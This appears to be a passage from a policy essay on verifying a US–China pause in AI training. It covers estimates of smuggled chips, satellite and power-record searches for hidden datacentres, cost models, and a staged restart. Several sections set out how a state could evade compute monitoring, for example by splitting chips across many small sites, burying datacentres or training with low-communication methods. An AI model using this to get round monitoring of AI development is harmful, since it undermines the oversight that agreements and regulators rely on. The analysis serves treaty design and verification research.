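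Some of the paperwork already exists. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists rules that the US government introduced in January 2026 as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. Chipmakers must check who their customers are, get proof that those customers check their own customers, and send chips to an outside laboratory that confirms their performance. These rules were written for trade and don't require anyone to show where a chip is several years after it is sold.

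### Smuggled chips

Export controls have made the records for existing chips less reliable by giving people a reason to falsify them. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) explains that since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful chips and has refused it by default for China.

Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

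Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the public allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these come from two cases, an American indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro (about 141,000) and the reporting on Megaspeed (about 111,000). Courts haven't ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch lowered the total to account for both uncertainties, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

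The scaling is the weakest step. Epoch assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that the authorities and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a median of 25%. Before the discounts, an 80% detection rate would scale the alleged total to about 350,000, and a 10% rate would scale it to 2.8 million. Epoch says the evidence is too weak to choose between those rates with confidence.

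The second method is based on sellers inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers that reporters had found by the volume each might handle, which gave a median estimate of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

Earlier estimates are broadly similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. One of the cases it collected was a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

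The smuggled chips are a problem for a pause even if the Chinese government is honest. Most of them presumably belong to companies that bought them for ordinary work, and the government may not know where they all are. It could order the owners to declare them, but the people involved might fear American prosecution, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty. Without one, an honest declaration could be several hundred thousand H100-equivalents short. A dishonest government could then leave some of its own chips undeclared and blame the shortfall on smuggling.

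A covert American project wouldn't need to smuggle chips, because Nvidia can legally sell to the US government and its contractors. Chinese verifiers would instead have to worry about defence purchases and cloud companies that buy more chips than they install. Researchers have studied this case much less.

### Chips that China makes itself

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that China is developing every layer of AI, from chips to applications. It still has far less hardware than the United States. Huawei's datacentre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a November summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

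Epoch's smuggling report implies that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. About 220,000 of these came from the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. That leaves at most about a million for all other legal imports and Chinese production.

The error can be large even when output is low. Suppose a Chinese factory processes 10,000 wafers, a tenth of the number in the earlier example, and outsiders know only that its yield is between 30% and 50%. It could have made between 180,000 and 300,000 working chips. That uncertainty of 120,000 chips is the same as from two percentage points of yield at the larger factory, although each Chinese chip would probably count for less than one H100.

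The cross-checks are weaker too. If the wafers, the packaging and eventually the memory all come from Chinese firms, the government could make their records agree. An American verifier could compare the records with foreign sales of chipmaking machines, which limit how much the factories can produce, but would probably also want inspectors inside the factories. China would also doubt Taiwanese records, because Taiwan relies on the United States.

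A secret chip factory seems unlikely for now. Koopmanschap and Barten consider one infeasible for frontier chips because of the size and complexity involved, and think it would be easier to find than the datacentre it supplied. They propose halting production at any factory the parties can't track.

### Looking for the buildings

Satellite imagery is the obvious first method because it can be collected without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what commercial images can reveal at two known sites.

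One was a 100-megawatt datacentre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Pictures supported a statement by its developer, Khazna, that work had begun in October 2024, but contradicted its later announcement, on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete. A picture taken on April 3 shows that builders hadn't finished laying the foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

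The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with about 200,000 chips. An analyst could identify the substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines. The local utility had published the capacity of one new substation as 150 megawatts, and a third substation of about the same size had roughly the same capacity. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines where the company had been offered permits for 15. A satellite image from October showed 12. This is a useful precedent for verifiers because outsiders found a discrepancy with the declared equipment and later confirmed that the company had dealt with it.

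In the same study, estimates based on the cooling equipment at Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. The gap between the low and high estimates is enough to power more than 200,000 busy H100s. Pictures can't show the chips inside a building, and they are much better for tracking construction than for showing whether a finished site is in use. The Federation of American Scientists also found that the method works best for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and is poorly suited to finding datacentres at unknown locations, and both case studies started from an address.

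Thermal images might help, though the study left them to future research. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can show details 3.5 metres across, compared with about 100 metres for Landsat. That's sharp enough to separate a bank of hot chillers from the roof around it. But many factories are also hot, and a thermal image doesn't show what produces the heat.

Size makes the biggest difference. Koopmanschap and Barten work out what an analyst would see as a site shrinks:

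| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Known datacentres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The largest of these sites would fit in about 2,000 square metres, and a building that small rarely has cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. But 3% of several million buildings is more than 100,000, so analysts would need to look for an unusual number of towers, not just one. Joshua Clymer's software for this kind of search found every datacentre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones.

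Electricity records are a second source of evidence, because a datacentre draws nearly constant power day and night, unlike most businesses. An electricity company would notice a 10-megawatt datacentre, but it would also notice a smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 large American cryptocurrency mines that officials had identified by 2024. A government can also control the companies that own the records, and a site that generates its own power might not appear in them.

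Suppliers' records are better evidence of who bought chips than of where the chips went. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch had traced about 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that owned them. It could place only 15% in a particular building, though it had concentrated on the largest sites. A treaty body with legal access to invoices, building permits and equipment orders should do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten expect many of the other 4.5 million chips to be traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for and roughly limit the largest possible hidden cluster to that size.

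Intelligence agencies may have methods that open research can't assess. The Institute for Progress recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without another country's cooperation. Intercepting network traffic would probably reveal little, because the heavy traffic of training stays inside the building. Instruments that pick up vibration or noise from cooling fans can help confirm that an underground site is active, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they're no use for a wide search. Insiders can reveal sites of any size, although a small datacentre has few staff who might talk.

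### Combining methods

If three independent methods each have a 50% chance of finding a hidden site, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. This is why verification proposals usually recommend using many methods together.

The methods are independent only if whatever defeats one has no bearing on the others. Suppose half of all hidden projects are careless and half are careful, and each method finds 90% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. Each method still finds 50% on average, but the three together would find 99.9% of the careless projects and only 27% of the careful ones (1 − 0.9³), or about 64% overall. A state trying to break a treaty would probably be careful, so the 27% rate is the relevant one. At that rate, a search that found nothing would lower the 20% suspicion in the opening example only to about 15%.

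Several detection methods can fail for the same reason. An underground site with its own generators avoids detection through both satellite images and electricity records. A government that controls the power company probably also controls building permits, and can question anyone who talks to foreigners.

Searches are also linked when one determines where the other looks. Epoch found candidates for its list of large datacentres in public documents, then confirmed them with satellite pictures. That's a sensible way to build a list, but the pictures can't count as a separate search, because nobody looked at sites that the documents hadn't already identified. Any test of a detection method has a related flaw, because its sample consists of datacentres that somebody already knew about, which are probably easier to find than the rest.

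The smuggling estimates also aren't independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS model, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch's estimate combines two methods, one with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million and the other from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch averaged random draws from the two, which narrowed the combined interval to between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two methods are unrelated, but Epoch notes that some of the same chips probably appear in both.

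Methods with different weaknesses are therefore more useful than a larger number of similar ones. Chip accounting and satellite searches are a good pair because a violator would have to defeat each separately, by forging invoices to explain the missing chips and by burying the datacentre and hiding its cooling plant.

### Published estimates

*Covert AI Projects*, a supplement that the AI Futures Project published with *AI 2040*, is the most detailed public attempt to estimate a government's hidden compute. According to a co-author of Plan A, its median estimate is that a competently run Chinese project could divert roughly 0.5% of the world's compute. The group suspects that an American project could divert about as much, but has analysed that case less. It also estimates the share of the world's compute that would remain unmonitored, with an 80% confidence interval whose optimistic end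 is 0.1%.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives a different figure, reporting the group's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. This estimate is a forecast and not a target in the deal.

With Epoch's total of 20 million, and between 1 and 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 with its share of the building, the estimates convert as follows:

| What the estimate describes | Share of world compute | H100-equivalents | Power |
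|---|---|---|---|
| Compute left unmonitored, optimistic end (AI Futures Project) | 0.1% | 20,000 | 20–28 MW |
| Competent Chinese covert project, median (AI Futures Project) | 0.5% | 100,000 | 100–140 MW |
| Existing chips not tracked down (Astral Codex Ten, on Plan A) | 1.5% | 300,000 | 300–420 MW |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025, median (Epoch AI) | About 3% | 660,000 | 660–920 MW |

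Newer chips do more work per watt, so a project using them would need less power. The stock has also grown since the end of 2025. In the AI Futures Project's scenario for 2029, 0.5% of the stock would be a million H100-equivalents.

The middle two rows are compatible because an untracked chip isn't necessarily part of a covert project. It may be in a bankrupt company's storeroom or a university basement. A government would have to collect such chips before it could use them, and every purchase would be another chance for someone to notice.

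The last row is harder to reconcile with the second. If smugglers have already moved 3% of the world's compute into China, a limit of 0.5% on what the Chinese government could divert looks optimistic. The likely explanation is that most smuggled chips are in commercial use, where a cooperative government could find and declare them. But if the owners of a third of the smuggled chips didn't declare them, those chips alone would amount to 220,000 H100-equivalents, or more than 1% of the world's compute, even if the government hid nothing itself. The 0.5% limit therefore seems to depend on a thorough search inside China that the Chinese government would have to conduct or permit.

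These figures are all estimates. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain. It lists the subject among those where more work would help most. A careful negotiator would probably plan for a range from 0.1% to a few per cent, and would want to know which assumptions explain the difference.

### The scale at which a search fails

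Koopmanschap and Barten propose that every policy for enforcing an AI agreement has a breaking point, a scale of computing below which it stops working. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. The first two don't depend much on scale. An inspector can cut the power to a small declared site as easily as to a large one, and a factory can record the serial number of every chip. Finding hidden chips becomes much harder as the sites that house them get smaller, so this task fails first.

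*Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), a plain-language summary of a research paper, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as the largest computation it has to prevent needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That threshold assumes nobody is deliberately hiding a computing site, and active concealment may raise it. The full paper accepts that nobody can rule out a concealed site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

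For a treaty between rivals, the higher figure is probably the relevant one, because a state that breaks a treaty will try to hide it. It's also close to the AI Futures Project's median of 100,000 chips, though both figures are too rough for the match to mean much. The 10,000 figure is based on a single piece of open research, as the paper acknowledges, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the paper doesn't consider how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, and the need for these checks could make even the two easier tasks difficult.

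The size below which a site escapes detection matters more as the computation needed for a dangerous system falls. If the requirement drops threefold each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four. Satellites might find a site with 100,000 chips but would have little chance of finding one with 1,000. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is already several hundred times too small for any outside search to detect. Enforcing it would depend on chip records, sales rules and people who report violations.

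Hidden chips wear out, and a covert project couldn't replace them if the parties tracked all new production. If 10% failed each year, a stock of 100,000 would shrink to about 59,000 in five years. If algorithms improved threefold a year, about five weeks of progress would make up for a year of failures. But if restrictions on research slowed that improvement to around 12% a year, as Scher guesses they could, the two effects would roughly cancel, and the hidden stock would stay about as dangerous as it was at the start.

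### Many small sites

A government could divide 100,000 chips among a hundred buildings and train across them with the low-communication methods that also weaken bandwidth caps. Each building would look like an ordinary business from above.

Dividing the chips among more sites makes the whole project safer for the cheater only if the risk of discovery at each site falls faster than the number of sites rises. If each of ten large sites has a 30% chance of discovery, the verifier has about a 97% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰). With a hundred sites at 1% each, that chance falls to 63%. With a thousand sites at 0.1% each, it's still 63%.

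More sites also mean more landlords, technicians and equipment orders, and discovering one site can expose the others. Similarly, Epoch notes that catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier shipments. A verifier that finds a hidden rack should therefore care as much about who installed it as about the chips. However, the chance of finding at least one site is lower if the sites aren't independent, since a state that has found a reliable disguise for one building can use it for all of them.

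### Phones, laptops and gaming cards

Billions of ordinary devices can also do the arithmetic that AI needs, and no chip accounts include them. Plan A, as reported by Astral Codex Ten, estimates that training one frontier model would require linking about 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. No government could do that secretly. The devices also have too little memory for such training, and their connections are too slow. Even with proper AI chips, the largest successful decentralised training run had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

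Plan A treats growth in consumer hardware as the main risk, but it wouldn't require anyone to have a licence for a laptop. If production were on course to double from its current level, which at present growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s, the plan would cap production with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI.

This may underestimate the effect of better algorithms. If they cut the compute needed by the same factor of three each year, the share of devices needed to match a 2026 frontier model would fall from 5 to 10% to 0.2 to 0.4% after three years, even with no growth in hardware. That would still be millions of devices owned by many people, and recruiting them unnoticed would be hard, but no longer absurd.

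Gaming cards are a more immediate problem than phones. The best ones cost a few thousand dollars and do perhaps a fifth as much arithmetic as an H100. Half a million of them would nominally equal 100,000 H100s, although their smaller memories and slower links would waste much of that capacity. Astral Codex Ten notes that an H100 costs about 40,000 dollars, so a cheaper device doesn't contain one, but this doesn't rule out covert compute built from gaming cards. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis, so their breaking point of 10,000 H100-equivalents applies only to specialised chips.

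Few companies make powerful gaming graphics cards, and Nvidia makes most of them, so a verifier could extend the chip accounts to large orders of these cards without tracking individual gamers. The reporting threshold would be hard to set, because one low enough to detect a buyer building a cluster over time through smaller orders would also cover orders from shops, film studios and universities.

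## What each level of certainty costs and what it buys

A government can cheat by training on hidden chips, by misusing declared chips, or both. A verifier with a limited budget has to decide which to make harder. A simple model can help with that decision, but it is only an illustration, and most of its inputs are guesses.

### Hidden and misused chips together

Let c be the share of the world's compute that is covert, and s the factor by which verification slows training on the rest. A cheater who controlled all of the world's compute could use the equivalent of at most

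c + (1 − c)/s

of it for forbidden training. Powering down the declared chips removes the second term for as long as they stay off.

| Covert share (c) | Rest slowed 10 times | Slowed 100 times | Slowed 1,000 times | Powered down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 10.5% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 1.5% | 11.4% | 2.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

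The first three rows use the estimates published with Plan A, and the last uses Clymer's assumption. Clymer notes that intelligence agencies' past counts of covert assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of 15%, and expects chips to be easier to count than missiles. That record makes 0.5% look ambitious, although an error in a total isn't the same as a hidden share.

In the 0.5% row, raising the slowdown from 10 to 100 cuts usable compute by nine percentage points. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 cuts less than one more point, and switching everything off cuts only another tenth of a point. Finding half of the hidden chips, by contrast, reduces the total proportionally more when the slowdown is greater. It lowers the total from 10.5% to 10.2% at a slowdown of 10, and from 0.6% to 0.35% at 1,000.

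Declared and hidden chips are equal sources when s is about 1/c, which is 200 if 0.5% of compute is hidden and 20 if 5% is. Above that value of s, money is better spent on finding hidden chips than on tightening control of declared ones.

A country's declared chips matter no more than its hidden ones once the slowdown reaches the crossover. For the same amount of hidden compute, a country with less compute in total reaches that point at a smaller slowdown. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that China has about 9% of the world's compute. If it hid 0.5 percentage points of that, the crossover would come at a 17-fold slowdown. If the United States had three quarters of the world's compute and hid the same amount, the crossover would come at a slowdown of about 150-fold. Chinese verifiers therefore need much tighter control over American datacentres than American verifiers need over Chinese ones.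 A treaty would presumably set the same limits for both countries, so China's stricter requirement should determine them.

The model makes several simplifications, which err in different directions. It adds the two kinds of compute as if they could work together on one training run with no loss of efficiency, which overstates what a cheater could do with hidden chips in another city. But it also leaves out the possibility that the two kinds of compute could split the work of reinforcement learning. Clymer thinks that a project with 5% of its compute hidden might then continue at close to its old efficiency. If so, the model's total is far too low.

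The value of s also varies. Under a bandwidth cap, it depends heavily on whether the AI model fits in one rack, and it will probably fall as low-communication training improves. Re-computation doesn't fit the formula well either, because it catches cheaters rather than slowing them down. The formula also covers only the time while the agreement holds, so it doesn't estimate how quickly a party could restart its declared chips after leaving.

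### Training time on hidden chips

If the world's stock of compute is 20 million H100-equivalents, a training run that used 5% of it for three months would take a million chips and about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A project with only 0.5% of the stock would need 30 months for the same run.

That assumes that training methods stay the same. If efficiency triples each year and the hidden project gets every improvement at once, then after T years it has done as much as today's methods would do in

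(3ᵀ − 1) / ln 3 years

on the same chips. It needs 2.5 years' worth, which it reaches when T is 1.2 years, or about 14 months. The same calculation for each slowdown, with 0.5% hidden and the cheater still controlling everything else, gives:

| Declared chips | Usable share | Time with today's methods | Time if efficiency triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed 10 times | 10.5% | 1.4 months | 1.3 months |
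| Slowed 100 times | 1.5% | 10 months | 7 months |
| Slowed 1,000 times | 0.6% | 25 months | 13 months |
| Powered down | 0.5% | 30 months | 14 months |

Fourteen months is probably too short. Engineers can add faster code or better data to a run already under way, but a new model design usually means starting again. If the project could not change its method after training began, its best plan would be to wait 11 months for better methods and then train for 11 months, for a total of 22.

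A hundred thousand H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about seven hours. If a government has hidden that many chips, nothing in the table stops it from exceeding a limit that low. Verification can give high assurance against hidden training only for runs that are large compared with the hidden stock of chips.

Plan A's own forecast is for a much longer delay. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a government hiding 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) and a decisive advantage. Under the simple model, the same government would finish the three-month run in seven to ten months. Both estimates can be right, because one run at today's scale may be a long way from a decisive advantage, and a hidden project also needs chips for experiments. Plan A also tries to slow the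 improvement of algorithms, and its estimate of more than a decade depends heavily on that succeeding.

### How fast training gets cheaper

The threefold rate comes from Scher and colleagues, who cite Ho and colleagues (2024). Ho and colleagues studied language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% confidence interval is five to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year.

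| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Time on 0.5%, improving mid-run | Time on 0.5%, method fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.12 times | Scher's guess for a ban on research | 26 months | 30 months |
| 1.8 times | Slow end of the interval | 18 months | 28 months |
| 2.8 times | Central estimate | 15 months | 23 months |
| 5.3 times | Fast end of the interval | 12 months | 17 months |
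| 10 times | Hypothetical, for research done mostly by AI | 10 months | 14 months |

This rate affects the result less than the size of the hidden stock does, because the project has little time to benefit from a higher rate. At a threefold rate, the 14 months would fall to seven if 1.5% of compute were hidden and rise to 29 if only 0.1% were.

But there are good reasons to distrust the central estimate. It measures how well models predict text, while much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The data also end before AI began writing most of the code at leading companies, and those companies don't publish the rates they see internally. *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter on AI research, gives a more recent figure. Accuracy per watt on a set of chat and reasoning questions rose by a factor of 5.3 in two years, or about 2.3 per year. But that figure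 combines gains from better models and better chips, and it applies to running models, not training them.

It's also unclear how much algorithmic progress would help a small project. One commenter in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario estimates that about 90% of it depends on scale. If that's right, many improvements save a lot of compute in the largest runs but little in a hidden one, and research would slow when researchers lost their chips. Other commenters expect someone to find a far more efficient method that runs on modest hardware. If they're right, any estimate based on past averages would be badly wrong.

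Keeping legal AI research secret would also limit what a covert project could learn from it. A Plan A co-author guesses that 38% of the legal sector's progress would leak in a form that a covert project could use if all research is public, 24% if isolated auditors release redacted reports, and 7% if the auditors can send out little more than an occasional yes or no. But the last option would leave the public with almost none of the information it needs to judge whether the legal projects are safe.

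### The price of each arrangement

A power-down wastes expensive hardware. At $30,000 each, 20 million H100-equivalents would cost about $600 billion. If chips stay useful for five years, switching all of them off wastes $120 billion a year, or $10 billion a month. The lost revenue would be higher, because the owners expected to earn back more than they paid. Inspectors would cost far less. At a site with 100,000 chips, fifty inspectors at $300,000 a year each would cost $15 million a year, or 0.5% of the value of the chips.

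The costs extend to unfinished datacentres. Capital spending by the biggest technology companies is expected to top $1 trillion in 2027, according to an April 2026 news report linked in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*. A long power-down would leave much of that investment without a purpose. The think tank also modelled what makes a datacentre profitable and found that time matters most. For an American site, doubling the price of electricity would cost less than a one-year delay, and moderate tariffs on AI servers would cost about a third as much as the delay (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A pause lasting several years would therefore hurt investors far more than any tax or tariff they normally lobby against.

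A power-down that left laptops alone would still allow a good deal of ordinary use. Clark describes 2025 research in which models small enough to run on a personal computer correctly answered 88.7% of single questions of the kind people ask chatbots. But the power-down would stop the agents that now do days of work at a time for businesses.

The usual cost target for equipment added to working datacentres comes from Cankaya's *System overview*, which predicts that governments and companies will accept a system that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the whole stock, those limits would be $60 billion and $6 billion. If idle chips lose a fifth of their value each year, a retrofit at 10% pays for itself if it lets a site restart six months sooner, and one at 1% does so if it saves 18 days.

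| | Services lost | Equipment and overhead | Secrets exposed | Delay before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-down | Nearly all at declared sites | Seals, meters and guards, plus $10 billion a month in idle hardware | Number and type of chips | Days or weeks per site |
| Bandwidth limits | New large models, and some work with images | Ordinary network parts and rewritten software | Very few | About a year for a secure version |
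| Re-computation | New models, unless the checks also cover training | About 1% of chips for checking, and software up to 5% slower | Few, if the sealed room works | One to two years |
| Whole-lab inspection | Few | Inspectors, and AI to read the records | Code, methods and messages | Little, by its advocates' account |
| Chip accounting alone | None | Auditors, and inspectors in factories | Sales, customers and yields | Can start now |

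The delays for bandwidth limits and re-computation are estimates by people who want the tools to exist. Clymer thinks governments could securely install limiters with a year of lead time and could probably add re-computation. Astral Codex Ten estimates one to two years for all of Plan A's monitoring. Nobody has built and attacked a complete system, so the actual delays could well be longer.

Re-computation would reduce the chips' useful output by around 6%, counting both the checking and the slower software. Valued the same way as the idle hardware, that loss is about $7 billion a year worldwide, compared with $120 billion for a power-down. That saving would make either bandwidth limits or re-computation worth developing, even if the method worked at only a fraction of sites.

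Chip accounting is the least burdensome measure and by itself achieves the least. It doesn't slow the declared chips, so s is one and a cheater can use everything it has. It does lower c, but that only matters once another measure has dealt with the declared chips. Whole-lab inspection also leaves s at one unless the inspectors catch the cheater. Its main drawback is that it exposes secrets, and ending the agreement can't undo that.

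These figures make the small budget for verification research hard to defend. Milton puts all spending on it so far at no more than £15 million, and a worldwide power-down would waste that much hardware value in about an hour and a half. David (in Somerville) argues that having the tools closer to ready would make a treaty cheaper and therefore more likely. The figures support at least the claim that it would be cheaper.

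### Whether near-certainty is worth the price

Scher and colleagues would accept very large sacrifices to reduce the risk from AI. They write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and they call even that much risk unacceptable. Governments already require strict precautions against accidents, such as those at nuclear plants, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The draft treaty's costs to industry and the loss of useful AI look small compared with a risk of that size.

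Suppose a cheap arrangement leaves a 5% chance of someone completing a dangerous hidden run, a strict one leaves a 1% chance, and such a run has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The strict arrangement then lowers the risk of extinction by 0.4 percentage points, which saves about 33 million lives in expectation. If it cost a trillion dollars more, that would be about $30,000 per life, while American regulators routinely justify rules that cost millions of dollars for each death they prevent.

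But the calculation assumes that money can buy the fall from 5% to 1%. In the simple model, replacing a thousandfold slowdown with a complete power-down reduces the cheater's usable compute only from 0.6% to 0.5%. Anyone who believes that one hidden run could be fatal should want the extra money spent on finding chips, and probably also wants limits on research like those in the MIRI draft. The 10% is also an estimate for AI development in general, and the risk from one secret project with 100,000 chips could be much lower, or higher if the project was careless.

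Clymer has the more modest aim of slowing training enough to gain a year or so for safety work and oversight. An agreement can achieve that despite some cheating, because if a violator gets three months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, the others have still gained most of the year. Cankaya takes a middle position in the *System overview*, asking that any evasion be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. Cankaya thinks huge costs would be justified to avoid a catastrophe, but aims for 1% because a cheap system is easier to get adopted.

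A game-theory paper described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468* suggests that modest assurance can be enough. It models firms that can stop or keep racing towards a disaster. The outcome depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. When trust is low, every stable outcome ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable. When trust is high, two rational firms almost never race forever. More evidence is therefore most valuable when it moves the parties out of low trust. At intermediate trust, a shared expectation that everyone will stop may help more than better sensors. The paper is about firms, though, and governments that fear a military surprise may need more trust than the model suggests.

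Others object that a blunt pause would hold back safety research, because much of it needs capable models to study and AI systems could do a large part of the work. Astral Codex Ten adds that a long delay is itself dangerous. The deal could collapse before anyone had used the time well, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. Better algorithms would keep making hidden projects more dangerous. The world would also go longer without AI that might help prevent other disasters, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. On this view, the parties should move as fast as they safely can and aim to finish within a decade or two.

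A Plan A co-author has put personal estimates on the difference. They give the chance of a "great future" under three conditions:

| | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten-year slowdown, well managed along the lines of Plan A | 95% |
| Ten-year uniform slowdown, with harsh compute caps and no exemption for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

These are one person's judgements, and no experiment could test them. They rest on the idea that the length of a slowdown matters less than what people do with it. A managed slowdown would let AI systems work on safety and developers choose safer but less efficient designs without falling behind competitors. A uniform slowdown would treat all research alike because the authorities can't tell safety work from other work.

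The 95% applies only if the plan is carried out well, which is a big assumption. If a failed attempt at a managed slowdown is no better than no slowdown, the attempt would need more than a 40% chance of success to beat a guaranteed uniform slowdown, since 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50%. The co-author also estimates about a 50% chance that a deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years, and around a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the others or comes close enough to force them to react. A uniform slowdown could fail in the same ways, so these risks don't settle which is better.

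The people behind Plan A disagree about how far to restrict AI development. In the discussion of the scenario, the AI Futures Project replied that "Plan S", a near-total shutdown of AI development, is a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A. The co-author whose estimates appear above thinks Plan S is worse, because a deal with a 50% chance of breaking down may not last long enough to justify stopping. One contributor to the scenario prefers heavy restrictions on the supply of compute, which might provide 15 to 30 years during which algorithms would improve more slowly. Much of the disagreement comes from different views of how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, since ten carefully managed years are of little use to someone who expects to need 50.

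### Off first, then on again

The parties can choose different levels of certainty for different stages of the agreement. They could power everything down first, then restart datacentres as they confirmed that the verification tools worked. The simple model suggests a rule for how many datacentres to restart.

Suppose they accept that restarted chips may add as much usable compute as the estimated hidden stock, but no more. If that stock is 0.5%, the share of declared chips that may run is 0.5% × s:

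| Slowdown the tools have proved | Declared chips that may run |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 5% |
| 50 times | 25% |
| 100 times | 50% |
| 200 times or more | All |

The first 5% would be about a million H100-equivalents. On current racks, at the speed Lucid Computing assumes, they could generate about 1,400 trillion tokens a month. Clymer puts Google's total at 480 trillion a month when it had roughly three million H100-equivalents. Demand has grown since, especially from AI agents, and real datacentres fall short of ideal speeds. Even so, hospitals, schools and ordinary chatbot users could probably have their services back long before the parties trusted the tools enough to restart everything.

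The 0.5% allowance is a political choice, and it could divide the parties as the number of inspections did in the test-ban talks of 1963. Negotiators could reduce that risk by agreeing on the rule before anyone knows how well the tools will perform.

To measure s, the parties could give a team of skilled engineers a restricted test cluster and several months to train something useful on it. If the team managed a tenth of normal speed, s would be at most ten. The test gives only an upper limit, since a government may have better methods that it keeps secret, so the parties should allow a margin. A monitor would also have to raise few false alarms during permitted work, which is still a problem for Kimpson's current sensor.

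The tests would need to be repeated. If all declared chips were allowed to run because tests had shown a 200-fold slowdown, and a new training method cut that to 50-fold, three quarters of the chips would have to be switched off again. Companies would hate that, and governments would come under pressure to explain the result away. A rule that switches a site off automatically when its tools fail a test would be harder to get around than one that requires a new decision each time.

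Starting with everything off puts the highest costs first. Waiting one or two years for the monitoring would waste $120–240 billion of hardware value. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes with a plan that instead builds up gradually from today's situation to the full agreement. This keeps services running and gives governments time to learn, but it also lets large training runs continue unchecked for a period. A gradual start seems reasonable while the danger is still some way off, but a poor choice in an emergency.

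Clymer's timetable suggests a compromise. If governments start developing the tools a year before an agreement, they will have worked on them for two years by the end of the agreement's first year. That might be enough time to prepare sturdier security features inside the chips. Work done before signing would shorten the time that datacentres spend switched off.

Training would resume last, because telling permitted training from forbidden training is harder than confirming that a rack runs only inference. *AI 2040* also recommends verifying inference first and training second. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that checks on inference could support a global pause on training, but warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into them. If nobody develops tools for verifying training, the restart will stall once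 existing models can run, and nobody will be able to retrain them. Developers couldn't correct a dangerous flaw in a model that a billion people were using, and safety researchers couldn't test any method that works by changing how models learn. A few heavily inspected sites for safety training, small enough for people to check most of the work by hand, would be a sensible place to begin.

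## What happens after a violation is detected

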